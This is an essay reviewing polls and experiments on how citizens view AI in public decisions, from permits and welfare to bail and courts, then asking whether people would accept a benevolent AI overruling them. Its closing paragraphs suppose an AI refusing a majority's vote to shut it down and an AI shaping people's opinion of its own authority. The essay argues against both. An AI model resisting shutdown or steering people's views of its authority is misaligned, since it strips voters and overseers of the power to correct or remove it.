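*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (2024) reports three studies of British respondents recruited through Prolific. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred that it advise these people rather than decide by itself.

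People can give AI little weight in a decision without rejecting it. *People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets, 2025) asked only about humans and found that people wanted all three groups to share influence, with the largest share depending on the decision. People who refuse to let an AI decide alone are therefore treating it much as they treat politicians. However, AI ranks below all three human groups.

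Even a small weight can settle a decision, which an adviser can never do. Suppose a council scores two sites for a recycling plant from 0 to 10, and the AI's scores count for 20 per cent. The councillors slightly prefer the second site, with 6 points against 5, but the AI strongly prefers the first, with 9 against 3:

first site = 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8

second site = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.4

The AI's choice prevails over the councillors' choice, and would at any weight above about 14 per cent. Someone who says that AI should have a fifth of the influence but should only advise has given two answers that conflict in a case like this. She probably means that councillors should take the AI's advice seriously, not apply a formula.

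The British respondents also thought AI more suitable for less ideological decisions, which would presumably include when to resurface a road but not how many refugees a town should house. They thought AI, like human experts, contributed to legitimacy more through its results than by giving citizens a voice or following a proper process. This fits their preference for using it on less ideological decisions, since good results are a stronger argument where people already agree on what a good result would be.

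### Permits and prescriptions in Denmark

A third of Danes would let an AI decide immediately whether they could have a building permit, according to a survey of 1,300 people in the University of Southern Denmark's *Danes' support for AI in their interactions with the public sector*. About a fifth would let an AI diagnose them and issue a prescription with no human involved (21 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women).

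Both questions described a fast decision, which would appeal to applicants who expect approval. They might feel differently about an instant refusal. The service was also optional in both questions, so the answers are closer to support for delegating a decision to AI than for replacing the planning officer.

Danish survey respondents agreed that AI could be more competent than humans at some tasks, such as issuing speeding tickets, but still wanted a human to make the final decision. Unlike the European polls on AI legislators, the survey found no clear differences between generations. Support was more closely linked to how often people used AI, but this does not show that using AI increases support, because people who like AI are also more likely to use it.

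### What people would trade in a permit system

Horvath, James and colleagues used a conjoint experiment in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023) to find out which features of an AI permit system matter to people. In December 2019 they asked 2,143 British adults to pick the system they preferred from each of ten pairs, five for issuing work visas and five for issuing residents' parking permits. For half of the participants, parking permits depended on where the applicant lived, which left officials little discretion. For the other half, permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot.

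A computer drew each system's features at random, so systems with and without a right of appeal were equally accurate, cheap and transparent on average. Any difference in how often people chose them must come from the right of appeal or from chance. In the visa task, that difference was 9 percentage points. Half the systems offered an appeal and people always chose one system from each pair, so they chose systems with an appeal about 54.5 per cent of the time and those without about 45.5 per cent.

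The table gives the same kind of estimate for other features, in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Nobody can appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Details of the algorithm are unavailable | −3 | −5 | −3 |
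| The administrator makes 75% of the decision, not 0% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

In all three cases, being able to appeal affected support more than twice as much as the largest human share in the decision. For need-based parking permits, removing the appeal reduced support for a system about as much as cutting its errors from one in five to one in a hundred increased it. People seem to care more about whether they can do something about a wrong decision than about how much of the work a human does. However, the descriptions did not specify who would hear the appeal, and many participants probably imagined a person.

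Horvath and colleagues found little sign that people minded an algorithm that was inaccurate or not transparent less when an administrator shared the decision, although they had expected this effect. Perhaps participants doubted that an official could catch the algorithm's mistakes, or perhaps "75 per cent of the decision" was too abstract to reassure them.

For need-based permits, where the official has to weigh individual circumstances, participants liked a 25 per cent human share best and gained little from a larger one. This is surprising, because one might expect people to want a human for such decisions. The effect was only 4 points and weakly significant, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, people may suspect that an official with discretion will favour friends, and see the algorithm as a check on that.

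These figures do not measure how many people want AI to issue permits at all, because participants had to choose one of two systems and every system used an algorithm.

### Tax, welfare and bail

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, compared AI with human officials. They asked 1,198 British participants from Prolific to imagine how their country ran three services: checking tax returns, approving welfare benefits and assessing defendants for bail. For each service, participants read one of five versions of the scenario.

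- Human officials do the work. They are slow and sometimes inconsistent.
- An AI does the work or makes the first assessment, and the text lists its benefits. For example, welfare applications take days instead of weeks.
- The AI brings the same benefits, but the state has become dependent on it. In the tax and welfare texts, the government has laid off so many officials that it could hardly go back.
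- The AI brings the same benefits, but people can hardly challenge its decisions.
- The AI brings the same benefits, but nobody knows how it decides, because the manufacturer will not disclose it.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their trust in government and their sense of having lost control. The questions on control covered the country's important decisions and whether "anonymous forces" decided things that affected participants' lives.

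| What people read | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but the state depends on it | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but opaque | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The benefits raised both trust and the sense of lost control. One of the two trust questions was whether the government always acts in its citizens' best interests, so people can apparently come to think better of a government's intentions or competence while feeling that they have less control over it. The sense of lost control rose modestly, and in the welfare case the rise could have been due to chance.

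The rise in trust somewhat overstates AI's appeal, because the texts compared a well-functioning machine with tired, error-prone people. The bail text described human judges as biased and tired, and their decisions as unpredictable. A text describing fast, consistent human officials might have raised trust just as much.

Adding a paragraph about a risk to a description of the benefits lowered trust by about a point, twice as much as the benefits alone had raised it. Between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI. Among people who had read about human officials, 45.4 per cent wanted the state to use more AI.

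Support for more AI in the state also depended on which service people read about. The paper's separate statistical models imply that about 55 per cent of people wanted more AI after reading about human welfare officials and a six-week wait for benefits, 45 per cent after reading about tax officials and 32 per cent after reading about judges deciding bail. The question was about AI in the state generally, so the percentages do not measure support for using AI in each role.

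Wuttke and colleagues see a danger of "failure by success", in which governments adopt AI because it works, and the public turns against it once its hidden drawbacks become visible. Their experiment makes this plausible, but its risk texts present disasters as established facts. The text about challenging tax decisions describes officials signing whatever the machine proposes, an AI handling the first objection, and, at the end, a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Almost any institution described that way would lose support. None of the texts describes an AI with a working appeal process and enough trained staff to overrule it, or human officials whose decisions nobody could challenge, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of AI from that of bad administration.

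### Whether information changes minds

The experiment by Wuttke and colleagues does not show that support for AI officials will collapse as people become better informed, because the effect depends on what they learn. Trust would rise if people learned only about shorter queues and fall if they learned only about mass layoffs and ignored complaints. An informed public would know how often each of these happens, but the experiment did not cover that.

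Even accurate figures may not bring people to agree. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested how Germans interpret statistics on how well AI allocates parking permits, drives cars and predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Such statistics can mislead. Suppose a trial finds that officials decided 90 of 100 applications correctly and an AI decided 240 of 300 correctly. The officials were more accurate (90 per cent against 80), but the AI made more correct decisions. Someone who likes AI may stop at the larger number, while a sceptic may go on to work out the percentages and see that the officials did better.

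In all three roles, people were more likely to interpret the evidence correctly when it suited their feelings about AI. Their views on how strictly the state should regulate AI distorted their reading only in some cases. Hemesath and Tepe also note earlier research in which being on the political left or right explained little of people's views on regulating AI. So the bias seems to come more from attitudes to the technology itself, such as finding it sinister or exciting, than from ordinary politics. If a government publishes an AI's record, good or poor, some people will probably misread it because it conflicts with their feelings about AI.

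General assurances seem to have even less effect. Biały and colleagues describe a Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues in which general information about AI ethics did little to change citizens' trust or support. Citizens' existing views, including privacy concerns and trust in government, better predicted their reactions.

Personal experience with AI may not change people's views on its use in government. In an experiment described by King's College London, workers worked under either a human manager or an algorithm, and weeks later answered questions about AI in policing, welfare and education. Having an algorithm as a manager affected their job satisfaction but not their views on AI in public policy, whether the experience had been good or bad. Expert commentary did change those views. People may well see an AI that assigns online tasks as a separate matter from one that can stop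 their benefits, so years of good experiences with AI at work would not necessarily make them favor an AI caseworker.

### Fear of discrimination by humans and by AI

Attitudes to AI officials also depend on whether people have the human alternative in mind. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment led by the political scientist Florian Stoeckel, with more than 11,000 respondents in eight European countries. Participants rated how likely they would be to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, both if an AI made the decision and if human recruiters did. The researchers randomized the order of the two questions.

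People who had first thought about AI expected more discrimination from human recruiters than people who had not. Those who had first thought about human recruiters expected less discrimination from AI. Both shifts favour AI, contrary to the usual assumption that raising the subject of automated decisions will only alarm people. However, the sample was large enough to detect even a small shift, so the result is stronger evidence that comparison affects expectations than that the effect is large.

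A poll that asks only about AI may overstate people's fear of it, because some respondents will be comparing it with an ideal official. The texts used by Wuttke and colleagues may have understated that fear, because they described human failings to everyone who read about human officials. Both approaches are reasonable, but people about to lose a familiar caseworker will be thinking of that caseworker, and how well she treated them could affect their answer more than anything a pollster tells them about AI.

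People can also expect less bias from a machine without wanting it to decide. An applicant with a gap in her employment history, for example, might think the AI less prejudiced than a person but still want to explain the gap to a person.

### Judges

Most people reject AI judges when asked directly. *What do Hungarians think about artificial intelligence?* (Ludovika University of Public Service, 2025) reports a survey in which 17.6 per cent of respondents were willing to entrust court decisions to AI, while 78 per cent agreed that humans should always make them. Fifteen per cent would accept a "robo-judge".

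Much of this opposition follows from doubts about competence. Although most respondents thought AI had the greater legal knowledge, 60 per cent thought a human lawyer could apply the law more accurately than software containing every statute, and 31 per cent thought the software would be more accurate. Someone in the majority who wants a human judge is simply choosing the judge she thinks is better. But the 31 per cent who rated the software more highly greatly outnumber the 17.6 per cent who would let AI decide:

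31% − 17.6% = 13.4%

At least 13 per cent of respondents believed that software applies the law more accurately but still would not entrust it with judgments, so they wanted something from a judge besides accuracy.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which ordinary people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than proceedings before a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when people could understand its decision. People who preferred the human judge seemed to do so mainly because they expected a more accurate result and more thorough consideration of the case. Doubts about whether the parties could speak their minds before an AI seemed to matter less.

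These remedies would make an AI judge seem fairer, but they wouldn't necessarily lead people to choose one. A court could also give human judges more time for hearings and have them write clearer judgments, and people might then see human judges as fairer again. The result is most useful for cases that don't get a proper hearing now. If a tenant would otherwise wait a year for a judge to spend ten minutes on her claim over a £300 deposit, she may find an AI that hears her out tomorrow fairer.

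For most public decisions, people are more comfortable with AI as an adviser than as the decision-maker, but in court even advice can damage trust. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review of attitudes to language models in court, cites a study in which people trusted judges who relied on their own expertise more than judges who used AI. It also cites American research in which over 70 per cent of people supported auxiliary uses of AI in the courts. These results could be consistent if people take "auxiliary" to mean help with forms or finding the right office, not help with the judgment itself. A judge who consults an AI about a sentence may seem not to have made up her own mind, and the defendant cannot know how closely she followed its advice.

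In bail and parole cases, an algorithm typically produces a risk score for a judge or board to use, so its role falls between advice and decision. Research summarised by Hemesath and Tepe suggests people are more willing to approve of such scores when the system is transparent and human decision-makers can adjust the forecast. This agrees with Bigman and Gray's findings on moral decisions, and it makes the ability to adjust the forecast crucial. In Wuttke and colleagues' bail text about dependence, judges formally had the final say but had stopped questioning the score. Trust in government was 0.57 points lower with this text than with the one about human judges.

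Judges are hesitant about using generative models. According to the same review of language models in court, a survey of legal professionals found that 9 per cent of American judges favoured using them and 68 per cent were uncertain.

### Which offices people might give up

The amount of discretion officials have can explain only some of these results. Speeding tickets and judges fit the idea that people accept AI where officials have little discretion and reject it where they have a lot. Need-based parking permits do not, since more discretion for officials did not make participants want more human involvement. The reason an official has discretion may matter. People could see a parking officer's discretion as an opening for favouritism, but think that using discretion is the reason for having a judge.

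The stakes of a decision are a better guide to whether people will support AI making it. More Danes would let AI decide a building permit than a diagnosis, and people wanted AI less after reading about bail than after reading about tax or welfare. A wrong parking decision is a minor inconvenience, while a wrong bail decision can keep a defendant in jail or expose a victim to further violence. High stakes can also increase support for AI if the human alternative is bad enough. Welfare applicants have a lot to lose from delays as well as mistakes, and welfare was where the AI's benefits raised trust the most (by 0.67 points, against 0.41 for tax and 0.38 for bail).

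NatCen, a social research institute, surveyed a British probability sample in autumn 2024. Many respondents wanted humans as well as machines to remain accountable for decisions made with AI, especially in justice and welfare, and 31 per cent preferred humans to make and explain decisions. Biały and colleagues describe a survey by Martinho in Portugal, which found that transparency and strong regulation mattered most for trust in AI in public administration.

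An official who only signs the AI's decisions would satisfy that demand in name only. Citizens could complain to her, but she could not explain the decision and might lack the time or knowledge to change it. This may be why human involvement had a weak effect in the permit experiment, where participants learned how much of the decision the administrator made but not whether she could overrule the algorithm. A right of appeal promised more, because it implies that the decision can be changed. Governments that want acceptance would probably gain more by keeping a few well-trained officials to hear complaints than by having many officials approve everything the AI produces.

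Albania has an "AI Minister", Diella, designed to handle public procurement, according to AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making. The title suggests the kind of political office that König's respondents did not want to give an AI, but choosing between bids for a road contract is more like administration. Polls could therefore find very different levels of support for the same system depending on whether they describe it as an "AI minister" or as software that scores bids. Distrust of the politicians who would otherwise award the contracts might also explain much of any support.

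Few of these offices exist to protect people from themselves. The nearest human equivalents of benevolent AI paternalism are officials with unusual powers, such as a judge who orders hospital treatment for a man who refuses it, or a benefits officer who pays a claimant's rent directly to the landlord because she would otherwise spend the money on other things. In the hospital case, the stakes are high and the judge has to decide what is good for someone who disagrees. Going by the results for bail and courts, people would be less willing to accept an AI in the judge's role than in a tax office, and would accept it only if, at a minimum, a human could reverse its decision on appeal. But the human would then have the final say over the patient.

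## What the findings imply for an AI assumed to be competent and benevolent

Most polls and experiments so far cannot separate objections to current AI and its owners from objections to being overruled by anyone, because respondents were judging AI as they knew or imagined it. A saver who tells a pollster that AI should not set her pension contribution may mean that current AI makes too many mistakes and belongs to companies she distrusts, or that nobody should overrule her. A competent and benevolent AI would remove her worry about mistakes, and perhaps about its owners, but not her objection to being overruled.

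### What people are judging now

Much of the distrust concerns AI companies. In a May 2026 CBS News poll, 78 per cent of American adults thought these companies were encouraging the use of AI in order to give themselves more power. But 71 per cent thought they were doing it to advance science and medicine, so at least 49 per cent believed both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that only 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Agnew reports that the Collective Intelligence Project's participants also distrusted AI companies far more than chatbots. Someone who rejects an AI decision-maker may therefore be picturing a company that profits from the decision.

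People also doubt that AI is competent. Gallup found that Americans still think AI does worse than people at every task it asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving and giving medical or financial advice. The share who think so fell by five to seven points for those three tasks, mostly because more people now rate AI as about equal to humans.

Doubts like these make a low level of support hard to interpret. Suppose 10 per cent of a country's people believe that an AI is competent and benevolent. Half of these believers would let it overrule them, as would 5 per cent of everyone else:

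0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 5% = 9.5%

In another country 90 per cent believe in the AI, but only 10 per cent of the believers would let it overrule them:

0.90 × 10% + 0.10 × 5% = 9.5%

A poll would find the same support in both countries. If everyone came to believe that the AI was competent and benevolent, and the new believers responded as the existing ones do, support would rise to 50 per cent in one country and to 10 per cent in the other. Pollsters would have to ask the same people both what they believe about the AI and whether they would let it overrule them to know which country is more like the real world.

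### What a survey would have to stipulate

Pollsters could instead ask respondents to assume that the AI is competent and benevolent. They would have to specify whether the AI is accurate only about the saver's arithmetic or also knows better than she does what she should want. They would also have to specify how much better its judgment is, since people might accept an AI that is right 99 times out of 100 but not one that is right slightly more often than they are.

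Benevolence is even vaguer. A benevolent AI could try to give the saver the old age she wants or the one it thinks she should want. It could also care about everyone equally and sacrifice her interests to help others, which would be well-meant but not paternalistic. Respondents who read only that an AI is "benevolent" will assume whichever version they like.

The question should also specify who controls the AI and can change its goals, since an AI that is benevolent today could get a new owner next year. Otherwise, people in different places will imagine different owners. Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes higher trust in AI companies and lower confidence in government among Asian participants, and the reverse among Europeans. The same "government AI" could therefore seem safer in Germany than in Indonesia even if people in both countries felt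 the same about being overruled.

Finally, respondents need to know whether people can switch the AI off. If the saver can do so whenever she likes, the question is about delegation. To ask about override, researchers have to specify that she cannot, and they should also specify whether voters can abolish the whole scheme.

Some respondents will not believe a survey's description of an AI as competent and benevolent. Most Americans wanted a human involved in reading medical scans even when Quinnipiac University asked them to suppose that AI had been proven more accurate. A survey can check for disbelief by asking afterwards how accurate and well-meaning the AI seemed. The analysis should not count only the people who believed the description, because they probably liked AI more to begin with. Randomly assigning respondents to descriptions with or without good intent would show more reliably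 how much the assumption matters.

People can also reasonably doubt that an AI is benevolent, since the makers of a manipulative AI would call it benevolent too. A survey can stipulate that the description is true, but citizens have no such guarantee about a real AI. The survey would therefore measure what people value, while support for a real AI would also depend on whether they trusted it.

### The 2026 Global Dialogue

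The Collective Intelligence Project's ninth Global Dialogue, held in 2026, comes fairly close to a survey about an AI assumed to be competent and benevolent, because some of its questions assumed that AI was more accurate than humans. None of the questions with published results assumed that AI had good intentions. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, but they were mostly young volunteers recruited online.

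Participants chose how they would most like community decisions to be made. Only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding on their behalf and 8.4 per cent chose a human doing so, while 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Answers to other questions in the same dialogue also varied with how much the AI would do:

| Role of the AI | Share in favour or comfortable |
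|---|---|
| Generating the participant's arguments | 30.6% |
| Representing the participant's arguments | 26.6% |
| Finding common ground that becomes the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% |
| Attending a meeting in the participant's place | 9.5% |

Most of the reluctance to let an AI decide was not specific to AI. Only 12.1 per cent of participants wanted anyone to decide for them, and almost a third of those (3.7 per cent of all participants) preferred the AI. The 3.7 per cent counts only first choices, so it leaves out people who would tolerate an AI deciding but prefer another arrangement. If preferring another arrangement counted as rejection, more than nine in ten participants would have rejected having a human decide for them, which is roughly what an elected councillor does.

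Whether people accept an AI's decision also depends on the alternative. Given a choice between a longer meeting in person and an AI that applies existing rules and reaches an answer quickly, 33 per cent preferred the AI. That is about nine times the share who chose an AI deciding on their behalf, although an AI reaches the answer in both cases. People may mind less when humans have written the rules, or they may simply want to avoid the meeting.

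For more serious decisions, the project asked participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Still, 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. If these participants accepted the premise, an AI more accurate than humans would not change their minds.

At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed with the explanation that humans are affected by the decision and the AI is not, so "we are the ones who make the decision". Making the AI more accurate or better intentioned would not answer this argument, because the AI would still not have to live with the result. The argument may rule out too much, since judges do not serve the sentences they pass, although they do live under the same laws as defendants and could one day be tried themselves.

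### Thinking AI would decide better and wanting it to decide

The 3.7 per cent is much smaller than the 36.6 per cent who agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives. Suppose that the same people answered both questions, and that everyone who chose an AI to decide also thought it could decide better:

3.7 / 36.6 = 10.1%

About one in ten people who think AI could make better decisions would most like it to make them. The share would be lower if some people chose AI for another reason, such as saving time. The two questions do not match exactly, because one was about government representatives and the other about community decisions. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most people who think AI would decide better do not want it to take over.

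The question about general rules gives a more favourable impression:

100% − 65.8% = 34.2%

This is the share who did not say "never", so it can include people who would let an AI make rules only in an emergency and people who were undecided. It also comes from a question in which the AI was assumed to be more accurate, whereas the 3.7 per cent comes from a question about people's favourite way of making community decisions.

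Support for benevolent AI paternalism could be lower than 3.7 per cent or higher than 34.2, because neither figure measures whether people would accept an AI overruling them for their own good. A woman who wants an AI to decide where the local bus should stop may say that it should never make laws, which puts her among the 3.7 per cent but not the 34.2. Her neighbour may prefer to decide about bus stops himself but let an AI make laws in an emergency, which puts him only among the 34.2 per cent. A gambler might refuse to let an AI do either but want it to stop him from betting. He would be in neither group, although he is the only one of the three who has accepted an AI overruling him for his own good.

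### Reasons to expect more support

Familiarity could make people more willing to give AI authority. The share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 per cent between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Frequent users are also more positive about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey, conducted from mid-June to mid-July 2026, of how a probability sample of 1,320 American adults expected AI to affect the country over the next ten years.

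| Use of AI in the past month | Positive impact | Negative impact |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9% | 54% |
| Once or a few times | 14% | 40% |
| Many times or almost every day | 29% | 29% |

Some of this difference must come from people who already liked AI and so used it more. But even if use caused all of it, and every American became a heavy user, as many people would expect harm as would expect benefit. Heavy users were also nearly as likely as people who had not used AI to think the government had done too little to regulate it (63 per cent compared with 71 per cent).

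AI use may not keep rising either. Annenberg had interviewed most of the same people in February and March. Between then and the summer wave, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 per cent, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent.

People might also get used to AI decisions without becoming enthusiastic about them. Experts consulted by Elon University expected people to keep letting opaque systems decide for them because they value convenience. This is a good reason to expect more delegation, but little reason to expect support for override, since an AI that refuses a payment or a lower pension rate inconveniences the person it refuses.

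A record of good decisions should persuade people more than a pollster's assurance that an AI is competent and benevolent, and experiments suggest that aversion to AI has weakened over time. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025, though anxiety rose too. But people may struggle to see the benefit of being overruled. A saver whose AI puts more of her pay into her pension would notice the smaller pay packet every month and wait 25 years for the larger pension. A man whose bets the AI blocks may remember the one that would have won better than the losses he avoided.

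Frustration with human institutions could also make people more willing to let AI decide. In the 2026 dialogue, 48.7 per cent said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. These people have less influence to lose, but they seem to want AI to give them more, and an AI that overruled them would give them less. 77.2 per cent of participants said they would be more likely to get involved if they had a personalised AI report on what a community decision would mean for their household.

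### Reasons to expect less support

American opinion has recently moved against AI. Gallup found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, close to the 40 per cent recorded in 2023. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026. Over the same two years, more Americans came to consider themselves knowledgeable about AI. People can evidently learn more about AI, and rate its abilities more highly, without viewing it more favourably. A more capable AI may worry them more, because 79 per cent expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs.

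Learning about risks could lower support further. In the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, a paragraph about a risk lowered trust in government twice as much as the benefits of AI had raised it. The security incidents of 2026 and the warnings from people who work at AI companies have given the public much more information about risks.

Polls about the speed of AI development show little clear effect from the summer's warnings. In February, before the warnings, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). An Associated Press-NORC poll published in October found 64 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two polls are not fully comparable, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were unsure,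 while almost everyone in the later poll gave an opinion. But worry about the pace of AI was clearly widespread before the summer.

Warnings may have had more effect on behaviour. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports on a September poll by Opinium, in which almost one in four Britons said that warnings about AI had led them to use it less or stop. Most of them had only cut down. The poll relies on people's own explanations for the change, and some may have been using AI less anyway.

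Many people also want to pause AI development. Public First, a research firm, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico in mid-September. Forty-eight per cent wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI, 31 per cent wanted it to continue and 22 per cent did not know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The French results were similar, with 48.3 per cent for a pause and 33.4 per cent for continuing. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* indicates that the pause option combined the aim of reducing risks with the view that AI is already good enough, so some respondents may have chosen it because they were satisfied with current AI rather than afraid of the next models.

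In the Opinium poll, 37 per cent of Britons wanted to pause the most powerful AI until stronger safeguards were in place, and 18 per cent wanted to stop its development altogether. People who want a pause could consistently accept an AI they knew to be safe, but those who want to stop development may have objections that safety would not resolve.

A poll on superintelligence comes closer to describing an AI that knows better than people do. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a late September survey of 1,000 registered American voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents opposed companies building it, and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control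 over it.

Under the definition, the AI is competent but not necessarily well-intentioned, and the question is about companies. The published figures also do not show whether people oppose superintelligence because they expect to lose control of it. Since 58 per cent hold one of these views and 61 per cent hold the other, the share holding both could be anywhere from 19 to 58 per cent. An assurance of benevolence might change many minds if that share is large, but if it is small, many opponents have some other objection.

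All these polls are therefore stronger evidence about how the public would receive a real AI than about how people would judge one they knew to be benevolent. Fear that AI will harm people is a reason to reject a system only if its good intentions are in doubt, though hardly anyone could be sure of them.

About eight in ten Americans in the Associated Press-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Respondents may have been thinking of control by society, by the government or by themselves, so they did not necessarily reject every AI that overrules people. An AI that parliament can reprogram or shut down is under human control even while it raises the saver's contribution against her will.

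More use and better results seem likely to increase support for AI advice and for delegation that people can take back. There is much less reason to expect them to increase support for letting AI override people, and the recent trend in American opinion makes rapid growth in that support unlikely. A long period without serious incidents could change this, particularly if the AI had a good record and a trusted owner.

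### Majority support and individual consent

Even if most people came to support an AI with the power to overrule them, this would not show that the people it overruled had agreed. Suppose 60 per cent of 1,000 savers approve of an AI that can raise their contributions. In its first year it overrules 50 of them, of whom 40 had opposed the scheme and only 10, or 20 per cent, had approved of it.

Such a mismatch is likely, because the people who want to pay 4 per cent have the most reason to vote no and are also the people the AI will overrule.

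The ten who did approve are a harder case. They may have supported the scheme for other people, or accepted it for themselves and then changed their minds. Approving a general policy is weaker than personally agreeing to let the AI refuse later requests, and people dispute whether even that agreement counts as consent. If the saver is glad at 80 that the AI overruled her at 40, her gladness may show that the AI was right about her interests, but she had still not consented at the time.

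Her gratitude would be less convincing if the AI had spent those 40 years talking to her. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 44.5 per cent of people reported feeling more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, and 4.8 per cent less certain. This does not show that AI persuades people to adopt new beliefs, but an AI that advised people every day could influence their opinion of its own authority. A later poll showing high support would then partly measure the AI's persuasiveness.

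A democrat can reply that laws also bind people who voted against them. Drivers who object to seat belts must still wear them, and workers who would rather spend their money now must pay into public pensions. If every law needed the consent of everyone it restricted, there would be hardly any laws. On this view, dissenters are entitled to an equal vote, a fair hearing and a chance to repeal the law, but not to a personal veto, whether an official or an AI enforces the rule.

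This reply is a good answer to the claim that an AI's decision is illegitimate just because the saver disagrees with it, but she still hasn't consented. A seat belt law passed by a majority is still paternalistic towards a driver who objects to it, and the vote only gives the state a reason to think that this paternalism is permissible. Many people also believe that a majority has no right to make some personal choices for others, such as whom to marry. And an opinion poll is not a vote, since nobody has debated the proposal or had a chance to campaign against it.

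An AI that judged each person separately would also differ from most laws. A driver can read the seat belt law before she gets into the car, while the saver might not know what the AI would forbid until it refused her. This difference is not decisive, because courts and social workers also make individual decisions, under powers that a parliament has given them. But they have to give reasons and people can appeal, and an AI would need similar limits for the comparison to hold.

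The democratic argument depends most on voters being able to repeal the AI's authority. A majority might vote to shut the AI down when the AI calculates that people will be worse off without it. If it obeys, it remains something like a law, and the dissenters can hope to win the next vote. If it refuses for the voters' own good, it overrules the majority as well as the dissenters, and the earlier vote in its favour no longer gives it democratic authority.
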